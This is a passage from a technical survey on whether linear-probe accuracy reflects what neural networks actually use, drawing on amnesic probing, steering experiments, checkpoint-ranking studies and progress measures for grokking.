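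The gap is easier to see in language models, because researchers can check what a probe predicts on the questions the model gets wrong. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) did this in *Legible Failures* with prompts that pair eight nouns with eight action words, add 64 random tokens, and then ask which action belongs to one of the nouns. They drew new pairs for every prompt, so a model couldn't answer from what it learned in training.

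They tested 16 models and fitted a linear probe to the activations at the last token of the question. In the 14 models with enough wrong answers, the probe's accuracy on the questions the model got wrong averaged 32.1%, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight words. When they asked about each noun in turn without changing the list, the probe's prediction tended to follow the question, so it was not just reading which words were present or which came last. In the median model, though, the probe was right on only 29% of the questions the model got wrong.

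Ravulapalli and Chadha then tracked the gap through pretraining in five sizes of Pythia, using six pairs per prompt. They probed the same middle layer at 7 to 14 checkpoints per model. In the models with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, probe accuracy rose almost steadily and ended between 0.65 and 0.71, compared with 0.167 for guessing among the six words. In the models with 160 and 410 million parameters, it showed no clear trend and stayed close to guessing.

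For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they sorted the wrong answers by whether the probe was right and whether the model gave the correct word a probability of at least one sixth. Each row covers 400 prompts, and the last four columns give shares of the wrong answers:

| Step | Wrong answers | Probe right, probability ≥ 1/6 (%) | Probe right, probability < 1/6 (%) | Probe wrong, probability ≥ 1/6 (%) | Probe wrong, probability < 1/6 (%) |
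|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 330 | 3 | 19 | 10 | 67 |
| 8,000 | 321 | 3 | 20 | 12 | 65 |
| 32,000 | 306 | 7 | 44 | 8 | 41 |
| 143,000 | 272 | 29 | 54 | 3 | 15 |

The model's accuracy rose from 18% to 32%, while the probe's accuracy on the remaining errors rose from 23% to 83%. Most of the improvement that a probe curve would show did not appear in the model's answers. The table can't show whether the same prompts moved from one group to another, because the saved results don't identify individual prompts. The researchers also chose the probe's layer separately at each checkpoint.

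A second implementation of the experiment on the same model showed no clear delay between when the model began to represent a pair and when it began to use it. The estimated lag was 0.06 powers of ten in training steps, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.21. The probe was already above the guessing rate at the first checkpoint, so the true start of its rise is unknown. The gap between the curves did grow, with the probe reaching 0.972 and the model only 0.610.

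Post-training can change a model's accuracy much more than the probe's. When OLMo 2 7B was fine-tuned on example answers, its accuracy on this task rose from 52% to 86%, while the probe's rose from 79% to 95%. OLMo 3's accuracy fell during reinforcement learning on code, the run in which a fixed probe deteriorated. With ten pairs per prompt, the model's accuracy went from 59% to 51% over 2,400 steps, but a refit probe's accuracy showed no detectable trend.

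### Why a right probe doesn't prove that information was lost

If a probe finds the correct answer in the last activations and the model gives a wrong one, the readout seems to have lost the answer. Ravulapalli and Chadha show with a small counterexample that this doesn't follow. Let the correct class $Z$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let the last activation be $R = Z$, and let the scores for the two classes be

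$$S = (0,\; Z-2).$$

The second score is −2 or −1, always below 0, so the model always chooses class 0 and is wrong whenever $Z=1$. A probe on $R$ classifies all of those cases correctly. But the scores also still identify the class, because −2 means class 0 and −1 means class 1. Adding 1.5 to the second score would make the model right every time.

The general statement uses conditional entropy. The model computes $S$ from $R$ and its choice $\hat Z$ from $S$, so

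$$\mathbb{H}[Z \mid R] \le \mathbb{H}[Z \mid S] \le \mathbb{H}[Z \mid \hat Z].$$

The information lost in the readout is the difference between the first two terms. Comparing a probe with the model's answers mixes this loss with the information lost when the model reduces all its scores to one choice.

To estimate how much information about the answer is lost in the readout, Ravulapalli and Chadha trained one decoder on the final activations and another on the scores of the 25 possible action words, then compared them on prompts with new wording. On the prompts that the last checkpoint of the 1.4-billion-parameter model got wrong, the two decoders had practically the same loss (a difference of −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.179 to 0.162). They found no evidence that the readout discards the answer.

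However, the test was weak. Each decoder had only 20 training examples per word, and their accuracies on these errors were 0.14 and 0.18, about the same as guessing among the six listed words. If neither decoder can find the answer, we can't tell from their equal losses where it went. The scores do give some evidence that the model was getting closer to the correct word, because the median gap between the winning word's score and the correct word's score shrank from 2.9 at step 1,000 to 1.6 at the last checkpoint.

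### Steering the model towards the probe's answer

An intervention can test whether the output responds to what the probe reads. Ravulapalli and Chadha added a vector to the activations at the last token and let the remaining layers run as usual. The vector was half as long as the activation vector and pointed from the answer the model had given towards another answer. That other answer was either the correct one or the one the probe predicted, and a random vector of the same length served as a control. The table gives the share of wrong answers that each intervention repaired:

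| Model | Step | Towards the correct answer (%) | Towards the probe's answer (%) | Random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 1,000 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| | 8,000 | 80 | 19 | 4 |
| | 143,000 | 89 | 64 | 8 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1,000 | 13 | 8 | 2 |
| | 8,000 | 46 | 16 | 3 |
| | 143,000 | 87 | 55 | 8 |

Steering can also make correct answers wrong. Across all prompts, steering the smaller model towards the probe's answer lowered its accuracy from 25.5% to 23.8% at step 8,000 but raised it from 32.3% to 75.3% at the end of training.

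Steering towards the probe's answer and steering towards the correct answer are the same intervention when the probe is right, so any gap between their results comes from model errors on which the probe was also wrong. In the smaller model, that gap is 61 points at step 8,000, so the probe must have been wrong on at least 61% of the errors. The later layers could already act on a good target by then, and most of the gain after that step probably came from a better probe. In the larger model, the response to the correct target also nearly doubled after step 8,000, so the network had become easier to steer.

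These results show that the output can depend on the direction the probe finds, but the model may not normally rely on that direction. A large change to the activations along it may produce a response that never occurs in ordinary use.

### Properties a network can encode without needing them

The older argument against equating decodability with use starts from networks trained on tasks where a property can't help. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. For one version of the task, they kept only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense. Tense can't help with that version because it is always the same. Two more versions held grammatical number constant, one for the subject and one for the object. For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally large samples in which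 these properties varied.

Probe accuracy was about the same in both cases. For one recurrent network, accuracy for tense was 82.8% with the restricted version and 82.9% with the other. The corresponding figures were 78.8% and 79.5% for subject number, and 75.5% and 76.1% for object number. The automatic labels used to select the sentences agreed with the established labels only 88% to 89% of the time, so some exceptions probably got through. But if the networks had learned the properties from the task, so few exceptions would be unlikely to produce near-equal scores.

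Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started with random word vectors instead, probe accuracy for tense fell to about 63%. This was still above the 50% expected from guessing, and accuracy was again about the same whether or not tense could help with the task.

In a synthetic task without natural language, a network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. The researchers put a *c* at a random place in half of the strings. A probe could tell which strings contained a *c* with accuracy well above chance, although the *c* was irrelevant to the task. Smaller networks encoded the *c* less well but performed the task equally well, which suggests that spare capacity lets a network retain irrelevant information. Probe accuracy for such a property could therefore rise or fall during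 training without any change in task performance.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use by removing a property from the activations and measuring the damage. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier with weights $W_i$ to predict the property.
2. Apply a projection $P_i$ with $W_iP_i = 0$, so that this classifier can no longer tell the classes apart.
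3. Repeat until a new classifier is at most one point better than always choosing the most common label.

They applied it to the last layer of BERT and let the model predict words from what remained. Before removal it predicted about 94% of the words, a high figure because in this version the input still contained the word itself. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions:

| Property | Most common label (%) | Probe (%) | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
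|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

In the last two rows, a probe identified phrase boundaries about 25 points more accurately than always guessing the most common label, but removing the boundary information did not lower BERT's accuracy. This result applies only to one layer and to words BERT could see. When BERT had to predict a masked word, removing information about the start and end of phrases lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions.

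Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy doesn't correlate with the damage across the six properties (p = 0.87). That result is fragile, because the rank correlation is −0.09 with raw probe accuracy but 0.77 once the share of the most common label is subtracted, and with only six properties neither value is reliable. The properties also fall in the same order whether ranked by damage or by the number of directions removed, from 738 down to 22. Elazar and colleagues decline to say which property matters more because the amount removed differs so much.

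### Interventions have confounds too

Removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions destroys far more than grammatical information. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for the first three properties and found that random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of them. For dependencies, word prediction accuracy fell to 8.7% after targeted removal and 4.7% after random removal. By the method's own standard, this result is not evidence that BERT uses dependencies.

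Mean projection is more precise. It removes one direction per class, the difference between the average activations of that class and of all the others. Removing dependency information this way lowered word-prediction accuracy to 79.5%, and removing fine part-of-speech information lowered it to 65.4%, while removing equally many random directions left it near 94%. BERT's word predictions seem to depend on both properties, but most of the original drop for dependencies came from removing other information. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports that a probe gives weight to other features even under conditions that favour learning only the intended one, so removing directions supplied by a probe is likely to remove some other information too.

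An intervention can also remove too little. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, used separate probes to check how fully an intervention changed the target property (completeness) and how far it spared another property (selectivity). They altered whether BERT's activations encoded a singular or a plural subject. In the last layer, iterative nullspace projection, which erases number, scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. A method that uses the same kind of classifiers to switch singular to plural scored 1.00 and 0.72. No method was reliable in every layer.

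If removal is that incomplete, an unchanged output doesn't show that the model doesn't use the property. But the check itself relies on probes. Canby and colleagues point out that their probes were never trained on activations without grammatical number, since no real sentence produces them. The low scores for erasure may therefore partly result from applying the probes to unfamiliar data.

Where researchers intervene also matters. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets correctly. A probe could read how deeply a bracket was nested, and its score and task accuracy both levelled off by about step 5,000. On harder versions of the task, removing depth from the activations didn't reduce accuracy at all, although the curves suggested that depth was part of the solution.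 Blocking the attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random connection.

The network may still be using depth. When Sharma and colleagues intervened on the vectors that determine where attention goes, the directions for depth and distance did have an effect. The same property can appear useless at one point in a network and useful at another. Steering has the same limitation. Ravulapalli and colleagues steered four small models outside the Pythia family at a fixed layer and strength. Even when they steered towards the correct answer, they repaired only 13% to 38% of wrong answers, so no probe could have done much better in that setup.

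### What to compare with the probe

The most informative first step is to score the network's own output at every checkpoint, on the same held-out examples as the probe. If the output has a limited set of candidate answers, the probe should choose from the same set. It also helps to report the probe's accuracy on the examples the network gets wrong, and how many there are, because at late checkpoints these examples are fewer and may be harder.

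If the probe is more accurate than the network's own answers, the next step is to compare a probe on the last activations with a decoder of the output scores, trained with the same labels and the same choice of penalties. If the decoder does as well as the probe, the scores still contain the answer, and the fault is in how the network's answer is picked from them. If the probe is reliably better on new examples, the readout has probably discarded something. In a language model, the decoder should be given only the scores of the candidate answers. The vocabulary is usually much larger than the number of activations, so the full list of scores normally determines the activations, and any linear probe on them could be rewritten as a linear decoder of the scores. A probe on an earlier layer can't settle the question, because the answer may have been lost in the layers between it and the readout.

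The researcher can then steer the activations to test whether the output changes. They should steer towards the correct answer, towards the probe's answer and in a random direction by the same amount, and count both the answers that steering corrects and those it makes wrong. If steering towards the correct answer has no effect, the layer or the strength is wrong, and the test cannot be used to judge the probe. If it works, removing the property from the activations with a precise method can show whether the network relies on it when it is not steered. A new probe should then fail to find the property, and probes for other properties should score as they did before.

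## Testing whether the probe orders checkpoints as the task does

A probe can agree with the task over a whole training run and still pick the wrong checkpoint. These six checkpoints come from an invented run, with rank 1 for the lowest score:

| Checkpoint | Probe accuracy | Rank | Task score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 2 | 0.22 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 3 | 0.35 | 3 |
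| 4 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.48 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 5 | 0.57 | 5 |
| 6 | 0.93 | 4 | 0.63 | 6 |

The squared rank differences sum to 8, so Spearman's rank correlation is $\rho = 1 - 48/210 \approx 0.77$. Over the last three checkpoints the two orders are exactly reversed, and $\rho = -1$. A developer who keeps the checkpoint with the highest probe accuracy gets checkpoint 4, which scores 0.48 on the task, although checkpoint 6 scores 0.63. With $a_t$ for probe accuracy and $p_t$ for the task score, the loss from choosing by the probe is

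$$L = \max_t p_t - p_{\hat t}, \qquad \hat t = \arg\max_t a_t,$$

which is 0.15 here.

The overall correlation is high mainly because both scores rise at the start. Six checkpoints form 15 pairs, and nine of these pair one of the first three checkpoints with one of the last three. Any quantity that increases during training orders those nine pairs correctly. Even the step number does so, and in this run it has a rank correlation of 1 with the task score. Saving more early checkpoints inflates the correlation further. If six more were added from the initial rise, where both measures give the same ranking, $\rho$ would reach 0.97, but checkpoint 4 would still have the highest probe accuracy.

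### Separate networks that probes rank well

The closest agreement between probes and fine-tuning comes from networks that differ mainly in size. Chen and colleagues trained 13 networks with SimCLRv2 and found a roughly linear relation between probe accuracy and fine-tuned accuracy across the full set. The rank correlation, calculated from their published scores, is 1.00 when fine-tuning uses 1% of the ImageNet labels, 0.99 with 10% and 0.97 with all of them.

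Network size has the same effect here as training time has in the invented run. The largest network has 33 times as many weights as the smallest, and ranking the networks by number of weights already gives a correlation of 0.90 with fully fine-tuned accuracy. The probe adds some information beyond size, but much less than you would infer from its correlation of 0.97 alone.

Li, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking Neural Checkpoints*, tested probes as a way to choose which pretrained image network to fine-tune. They fine-tuned every candidate on four datasets with many different settings, kept the best accuracy, and compared the resulting order with the probe's. They measured the agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, as Dai and colleagues did for DSE:

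| Candidates | Kendall's $\tau$ for the probe | Accuracy of the probe's choice, as a share of the best (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 ResNet-50s from four stages of training on each of three datasets | 0.69 | 99.95 |
| 16 ResNet-50s from different training methods | 0.53 | 99.63 |
| 13 different architectures | 0.37 | 99.66 |

A $\tau$ of 0.69 means that the probe ordered about 84% of pairs correctly, but it did so only when the researchers trained it to convergence. After one epoch of probe training, $\tau$ for the same 12 networks was 0.24. Ranking the networks by fine-tuning them for five epochs gave a lower $\tau$ (0.58) than the converged probe and took about thirteen times as much computation.

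The last column makes the probe look better than it is, because most of the candidates were good. Among the 12 networks, a measure based on mutual information had a $\tau$ of −0.18, but the network it chose still reached 95% of the best accuracy.

The result in the first row could come entirely from the probe's ability to tell which dataset suits the task, so it isn't evidence about how the probe orders checkpoints of one run. The twelve networks form 66 pairs, and only 18 of them join two stages of training on the same dataset. A probe that ordered the other 48 pairs correctly and guessed on these 18 would have an average $\tau$ of 48/66, or 0.73, which is higher than the measured value. The order within a run sometimes mattered, since the last stage was not always the best one to fine-tune.

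Marks and colleagues also asked which ImageNet test best predicts how their 26 networks score on eleven other datasets. Linear probing did best, with an average rank correlation of 0.85. Some of the scores it predicted were also probe accuracies, so that average partly measures how well one probe's rankings match another's. The best predictor of fine-tuned accuracy on the other datasets was fine-tuning on a tenth of the ImageNet labels. Fine-tuning on all the labels predicted it less well than the probe did, so a test that more closely resembles the target isn't necessarily a better predictor.

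### Methods that trade places after fine-tuning

The best-known reversal involves masked autoencoders such as MAE and contrastive networks such as MoCo v3, which learn to match altered views of the same picture. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Self-Supervised Lightweight Vision Transformers*, trained the same small network, with 5.7 million weights, by a method of each kind. They then probed it and fine-tuned it on several datasets. Accuracies are in per cent:

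| Dataset | Training images | Probe, MAE | Probe, MoCo v3 | Fine-tuned, MAE | Fine-tuned, MoCo v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 2,000 | 48.9 | 93.2 | 85.8 | 94.8 |
| Car models | 8,000 | 8.8 | 44.5 | 78.8 | 83.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 31.0 | 73.4 | 78.9 | 83.9 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 438,000 | 1.4 | 36.2 | 60.6 | 54.5 |
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 23.3 | 62.1 | 78.0 | 76.8 |

The contrastive network has the higher probe accuracy on every dataset. After fine-tuning, it still does better on the three smaller datasets, but the masked autoencoder does better on the two large ones. On iNaturalist, the masked autoencoder has a probe accuracy of 1.4%, yet it beats the contrastive network by six points after fine-tuning.

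Wang, Gao and colleagues attribute this to which layers fine-tuning depends on. They kept only the first few layers of each pretrained network, reset the others to random values, and fine-tuned on ImageNet. Most of the benefit of pretraining remained, so the later layers can be relearned when there are plenty of labels. With few labels, fine-tuning depends more on the pretrained later layers. A probe on the last layer measures those later layers but doesn't measure how good a starting point the earlier ones provide.

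Lee and colleagues found that normalising the activations narrowed the gap in probe accuracy between the two methods, so part of that gap may also come from how the probe was fitted.

Marks and colleagues attribute the usual difference between the two families to architecture. In their comparison, DINO and MoCo v3 both did relatively better after fine-tuning when they used a vision transformer rather than a ResNet, and most masked methods use transformers. Architecture may explain much of the pattern across published networks, but it can't explain the difference in the table above, because both methods there train the same transformer.

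### A planner that uses the activations as they are

Fine-tuning changes the activations before the task uses them. In some systems the task uses them unchanged, and the probe can still mislead. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, studied models that help a simulated robot to plan. An encoder turns a camera image into an activation vector, and a predictor estimates how that vector will change after a series of actions. The planner tries many series of actions and picks the one whose predicted final vector $\hat z_H$ is closest to the vector $z_g$ of a picture of the goal. Its cost is

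$$c = \lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert^2 .$$

They trained a baseline and three variants with extra training objectives, such as predicting which action led from one image to the next. Then they fitted linear probes for the state of the scene, for the last action, and for the action that leads towards the goal. The task was to push a block into position:

| Model | State probe ($R^2$) | Action probe ($R^2$) | Goal-action probe ($R^2$) | Planning success (%) |
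|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 49.3 |
| One extra objective | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 64.0 |
| Four extra objectives | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 71.3 |
| Two extra objectives | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 92.7 |

Each probe's scores differ by at most 0.03 between models, while planning success ranges from 49% to 93%. The action probe ranks the models in order of planning success, apart from one tie, but the differences in its scores are too small to show how widely success varies.

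For example, let the activations be $z = (x, 10u)$, where $x$ is the position of the block and $u$ is a detail that hardly matters. A linear probe recovers $x$ perfectly because it learns a separate weight for each activation. The planner can't reweight the activations, and it scores plans by their squared distance from the goal in $z$. A plan that misses the goal by 1 in $x$ and gets $u$ right scores 1, while a plan that gets $x$ right and misses by 0.2 in $u$ scores 4. The planner selects the plan with the lower score, which is the worse plan because it puts the block in the wrong position.

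To measure this directly, Wang, Zuo and colleagues drew 64 random action sequences for each of 30 start-goal pairs and compared the planner's cost with the real distance from the goal in the simulator. The average rank correlation was 0.28 for the baseline and between 0.41 and 0.42 for the other three models. So the geometry improved, but this measure doesn't separate the three better models, whose success rates ranged from 64% to 93%. Among the final candidates the planner chose from, the correlation was close to zero for every model.

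These were four separately trained models after one epoch, with one run each, not checkpoints of a single run. The gap nearly closed after ten epochs, when the best variant succeeded in 98.7% of trials, compared with a published 96% for the baseline. Much of the 43-point difference therefore reflected how fast the models learned to plan, which the probes did not detect because their scores were already high.

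Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, found the same insensitivity when reproducing the baseline on a simpler navigation task. A probe for the agent's position was nearly perfect in every configuration, including those whose predictor never converged. One-step prediction accuracy, a measure closer to planning, ordered three checkpoints correctly for nearby goals but not for distant ones, where the least accurate model planned best.

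### Late checkpoints of one run

Apart from the 18 pairs in *Ranking Neural Checkpoints*, the comparisons so far are between separately trained networks. DINOv3 compares checkpoints within one run, and its classification and segmentation probes rank the late ones in opposite orders.

A recent language-model run allows a detailed test of the same kind of ranking, with benchmark scores in place of probe accuracy. SII and Xinxu AI trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 11.8 trillion tokens. *No Second Run* (2026), their report on the project, lists the average benchmark score of each of 23 checkpoints before and after a short fine-tuning on 6.3 billion tokens of mathematics, science, code and instructions. The developers fine-tuned the 13 earlier checkpoints for two epochs and the 10 later ones for one epoch, so the two groups need separate rankings.

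The rank correlation between the scores before and after fine-tuning was 0.80 in the earlier group and 0.44 in the later one. The earlier group also contains a real counterpart to the invented run. Its last six checkpoints were:

| Step | Score before fine-tuning | Score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 123,000 | 60.96 | 65.34 |
| 138,000 | 60.94 | 65.98 |
| 159,000 | 61.41 | 66.22 |
| 180,000 | 61.31 | 65.98 |
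| 195,000 | 60.92 | 66.61 |
| 210,000 | 60.76 | 66.83 |

Over these six checkpoints, the rank correlation between the benchmark scores before and after fine-tuning is about −0.55. Choosing the checkpoint with the best score before fine-tuning would give a fine-tuned score 0.61 points below the best in this group and 1.07 below the best in the later one. The last checkpoint has the best fine-tuned score in both groups. Step number alone has a rank correlation of 0.96 with the fine-tuned score in both groups, so here it was a better guide than the benchmark scores before fine-tuning.

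The evidence for a real reversal is weak. The scores before fine-tuning differ by less than a point, the developers fine-tuned each checkpoint only once, and six checkpoints are too few for a correlation of −0.55 to be significant. The gain after fine-tuning is better supported because it continues over many checkpoints. A developer who watched only the first column might have stopped training too early.

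### Task scores that swing

A probe can also fail the comparison because the task score is unstable. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave checkpoints of OLMo 3 32B lists of sums whose answers ran 1, 2, 3 and so on, each followed by a final sum whose answer broke the sequence. The model answered 81% of the final sums correctly after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. At the middle checkpoint, it presumably continued the sequence and ignored the sum.

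Ordinary noise doesn't explain these swings. Each score is an average over four random draws of the examples, and one further training step hardly changed the model's output probabilities. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints made the swings smaller but didn't remove them. The same model's scores were stable on ten common datasets for tasks such as sentiment and topic classification. The swings seem to affect tests where the model can follow an easy pattern instead of giving the right answer.

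No probe with a smooth curve could rank those three checkpoints correctly, and its failure wouldn't show that it reads arithmetic badly. The choice of test matters just as much. Wen, Wu and colleagues gave models film reviews with flipped labels, so that praise counted as negative, and the checkpoints' scores on two collections of reviews had a correlation of only 0.43. When scores on two versions of nearly the same task are this weakly correlated, a probe's scores can't closely match both.

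The swings can also affect results after further training. The researchers picked one checkpoint that had done consistently well on their tests, at 4.5 trillion tokens, and one that had done consistently badly, at 4.9 trillion. After the same fine-tuning on mathematics, the earlier one correctly answered 36.3% of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the later one 29.8%. The earlier one also beat the final pretraining checkpoint, so the last checkpoint was not the best choice for this target, unlike in SII and Xinxu AI's run.

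Changing the test procedure can affect the success rate even more than changing the checkpoint. Singh evaluated one published checkpoint of the planning model on the same 50 episodes with two ways of constructing the goal. Its success rate was 84% with one and 8% with the other.

### How noise limits the correlation

Ordinary sampling noise in the task score lowers the rank correlation even if the probe is perfect. Call the reliability $r$ of a measure the share of its variance between checkpoints that reflects real differences. If the errors of the two measures are independent, then approximately

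$$\rho_{\text{measured}} \approx \rho_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_a\, r_p},$$

where $r_a$ is the reliability of the probe accuracy and $r_p$ that of the task score. Suppose that the true scores of the late checkpoints have a standard deviation of half a point and that each measured score has a standard error of one point. Then $r_p = 0.25/(0.25+1) = 0.2$, and an error-free probe that ranks the checkpoints perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.45 with the measured scores.

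Over a whole run, the same noise would hardly matter. If the true scores had a standard deviation of ten points, $r_p$ would be 0.99. Including early checkpoints therefore raises the correlation both by adding pairs that are easy to order and by widening the spread of true scores relative to the noise.

A researcher can estimate $r_p$ by scoring each checkpoint on the task twice, with different questions or different fine-tuning seeds, and correlating the two sets of scores. If the two sets correlate poorly late in the run, a low correlation between task score and probe accuracy there isn't evidence against the probe.

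### The fine-tuning budget can change the winner

"Task performance after fine-tuning" is not one target, because the best starting point can depend on how much fine-tuning follows. SII and Xinxu AI describe this with a line for each model $m$:

$$s_m(N) = b_m + k_m \log_{10}\frac{N}{N_0},$$

where $N$ is the amount of fine-tuning data, $b_m$ is the score at the smallest amount $N_0$, and $k_m$ is the gain from ten times as much data. If one model starts at 40 and gains 4 points per tenfold increase, and another starts at 34 and gains 10, the second overtakes the first at $10N_0$. A probe gives each model a single number, so its ranking can be right on only one side of that point.

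*No Second Run* reports that models with a lower initial score can overtake others in this way, but it compares different models and leaves checkpoints of one run to future work. The order also changed between two of Chen and colleagues' networks. With 1% of the labels, a double-width ResNet-50 scored 66.3% and a ResNet-152 of normal width scored 64.0%, but with all the labels the ResNet-152 was slightly ahead. The probe ranked the ResNet-50 higher, which was correct only with 1% of the labels. The masked autoencoder and the contrastive network change order for a similar reason, although in their case both the dataset and the number of labels differ.

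### A test procedure

The test needs an existing run, preferably one with the same recipe as the runs that the probe will later be used to monitor:

1. **Fix the target.** Write down the task, the test procedure, the amount of fine-tuning and the rule for choosing among checkpoints before looking at any scores. Wang, Zuo and colleagues did this for their ten-epoch comparison. Their success rates went up and down between epochs, so they settled on the tenth in advance and did not pick the best epoch for each model.
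2. **Choose the late window.** It should contain the checkpoints that a developer would seriously consider keeping, for example those from the last third of the run. Choosing the window by step number is safer than choosing it by probe accuracy, because a window in which all probe scores are nearly equal leaves the probe little to rank.
3. **Score about ten checkpoints from the window on both measures.** All of them should get the same probe procedure and the same test questions. In SII and Xinxu AI's setup, one epoch of fine-tuning for each of ten checkpoints would process about 63 billion tokens, or 0.5% of what the pretraining run processed.
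4. **Compute the rank correlation within the window and the loss $L$ from choosing by the probe.** Compare both with what simpler rules achieve.
5. **Repeat with other seeds,** for the probe, for fine-tuning and, if possible, for the training run itself.

Comparing the probe with simpler rules often settles whether it is worth using. In the invented run, picking one of the last three checkpoints at random would lose 0.07 on average and keeping the last one would lose nothing, so the probe, which loses 0.15, does worse than either. Over all six checkpoints, a random choice would lose 0.24 on average, so the probe would look useful.

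A rank correlation over only a few checkpoints is weak evidence. Two unrelated measures put three checkpoints in opposite orders one time in six. To be significant at the usual 5% level, $|\rho|$ must be at least 0.89 for six checkpoints and about 0.65 for ten. Neither the invented run's 0.77 nor the 0.44 for SII and Xinxu AI's ten later checkpoints is significant by this standard. Even these thresholds are too lenient for a single run, because they assume that every order is equally likely by chance, but scores that drift slowly produce long ordered stretches.

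Noise also makes the loss $L$ too large on average, even when the probe has chosen well, because the best of ten measured scores is partly due to luck. Finding the best checkpoint with one set of questions, then scoring both it and the probe's choice with another, removes this bias.

Repeating the probe fit with new seeds shows how much of the ranking comes from fitting the probe, and repeating fine-tuning with new seeds shows the noise in the target. Only new training runs can show whether the relation holds beyond one run, because all checkpoints from a run share the same chance factors. In the planning experiments, the baseline's success rate had a standard deviation of 12 points over three evaluation seeds, which doesn't include any variation between training runs.

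A probe trained to predict task success, as in Liu and colleagues' work, needs this test as much as any other probe, because its average prediction can change too little when the model changes.

Choosing by the probe is reasonable if the correlation in the late window is clearly positive over several runs and this choice loses less than taking the last checkpoint. If the result is weaker, the probe may still be good enough to draw up a shortlist. In Li, Jia and colleagues' group of 12 networks, the best network was among the probe's top three for all four datasets, but among the 13 architectures this held for only one of the four. In the invented run, the probe's top three are checkpoints 4, 5 and 6, so scoring those three on the task would find the best one.

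## Measures to read beside probe accuracy

A probe needs a property chosen in advance and labelled examples of it, and its accuracy doesn't show whether the network uses the information the probe finds. Progress measures can test the network's own mechanism, but someone has to work out that mechanism first. Label-free measures need only unlabelled examples, but they can improve while the network loses information.

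### Progress measures from a known mechanism

A progress measure changes steadily during training before a visible jump in task performance. The best-known examples come from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means finding the remainder when the sum is divided by 113. It trained on 30% of the possible pairs and grokked after about 10,000 epochs.

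They then worked out the algorithm in the finished network. It turns each number into angles, adds the angles, and compares the totals with those of every possible answer. For inputs $a$ and $b$, the score of answer $c$ is roughly

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big), \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113},$$

with only five frequencies, $k = 14, 35, 41, 42$ and $52$. At the right answer every cosine is 1. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

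Both of their main progress measures use these frequencies:

1. Run the checkpoint on all pairs of inputs and write its scores as a sum of waves in $a$ and $b$ (a two-dimensional Fourier transform).
2. For the restricted loss, keep only the constant term and the waves that make up $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$ at the five frequencies, and compute the loss from what remains.
3. For the excluded loss, remove the waves at the five frequencies, keep all the others, and compute the loss on the training pairs.

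The general algorithm depends entirely on a few waves. Removing them hardly affects memorised answers, which should be spread over many waves. A rising excluded loss therefore means that the network is relying less on memory and more on the algorithm to answer the training pairs.

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
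| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

The ordinary loss curves stayed flat for 8,000 epochs while the algorithm formed. Test loss dropped only when weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, removed the memorised solution. Unlike a probe, both measures use the network's own output, so they show how much its answers depend on the algorithm. Interventions on the trained network support this reading, since removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%.

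The drawback is that the five frequencies come from the finished network. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, researchers typically analyse the mechanism at the end of training and then apply the measure to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues also point out that their measures took a lot of manual work, apply to only one task, and can't predict when the jump will come.

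### Hidden progress in sparse parity

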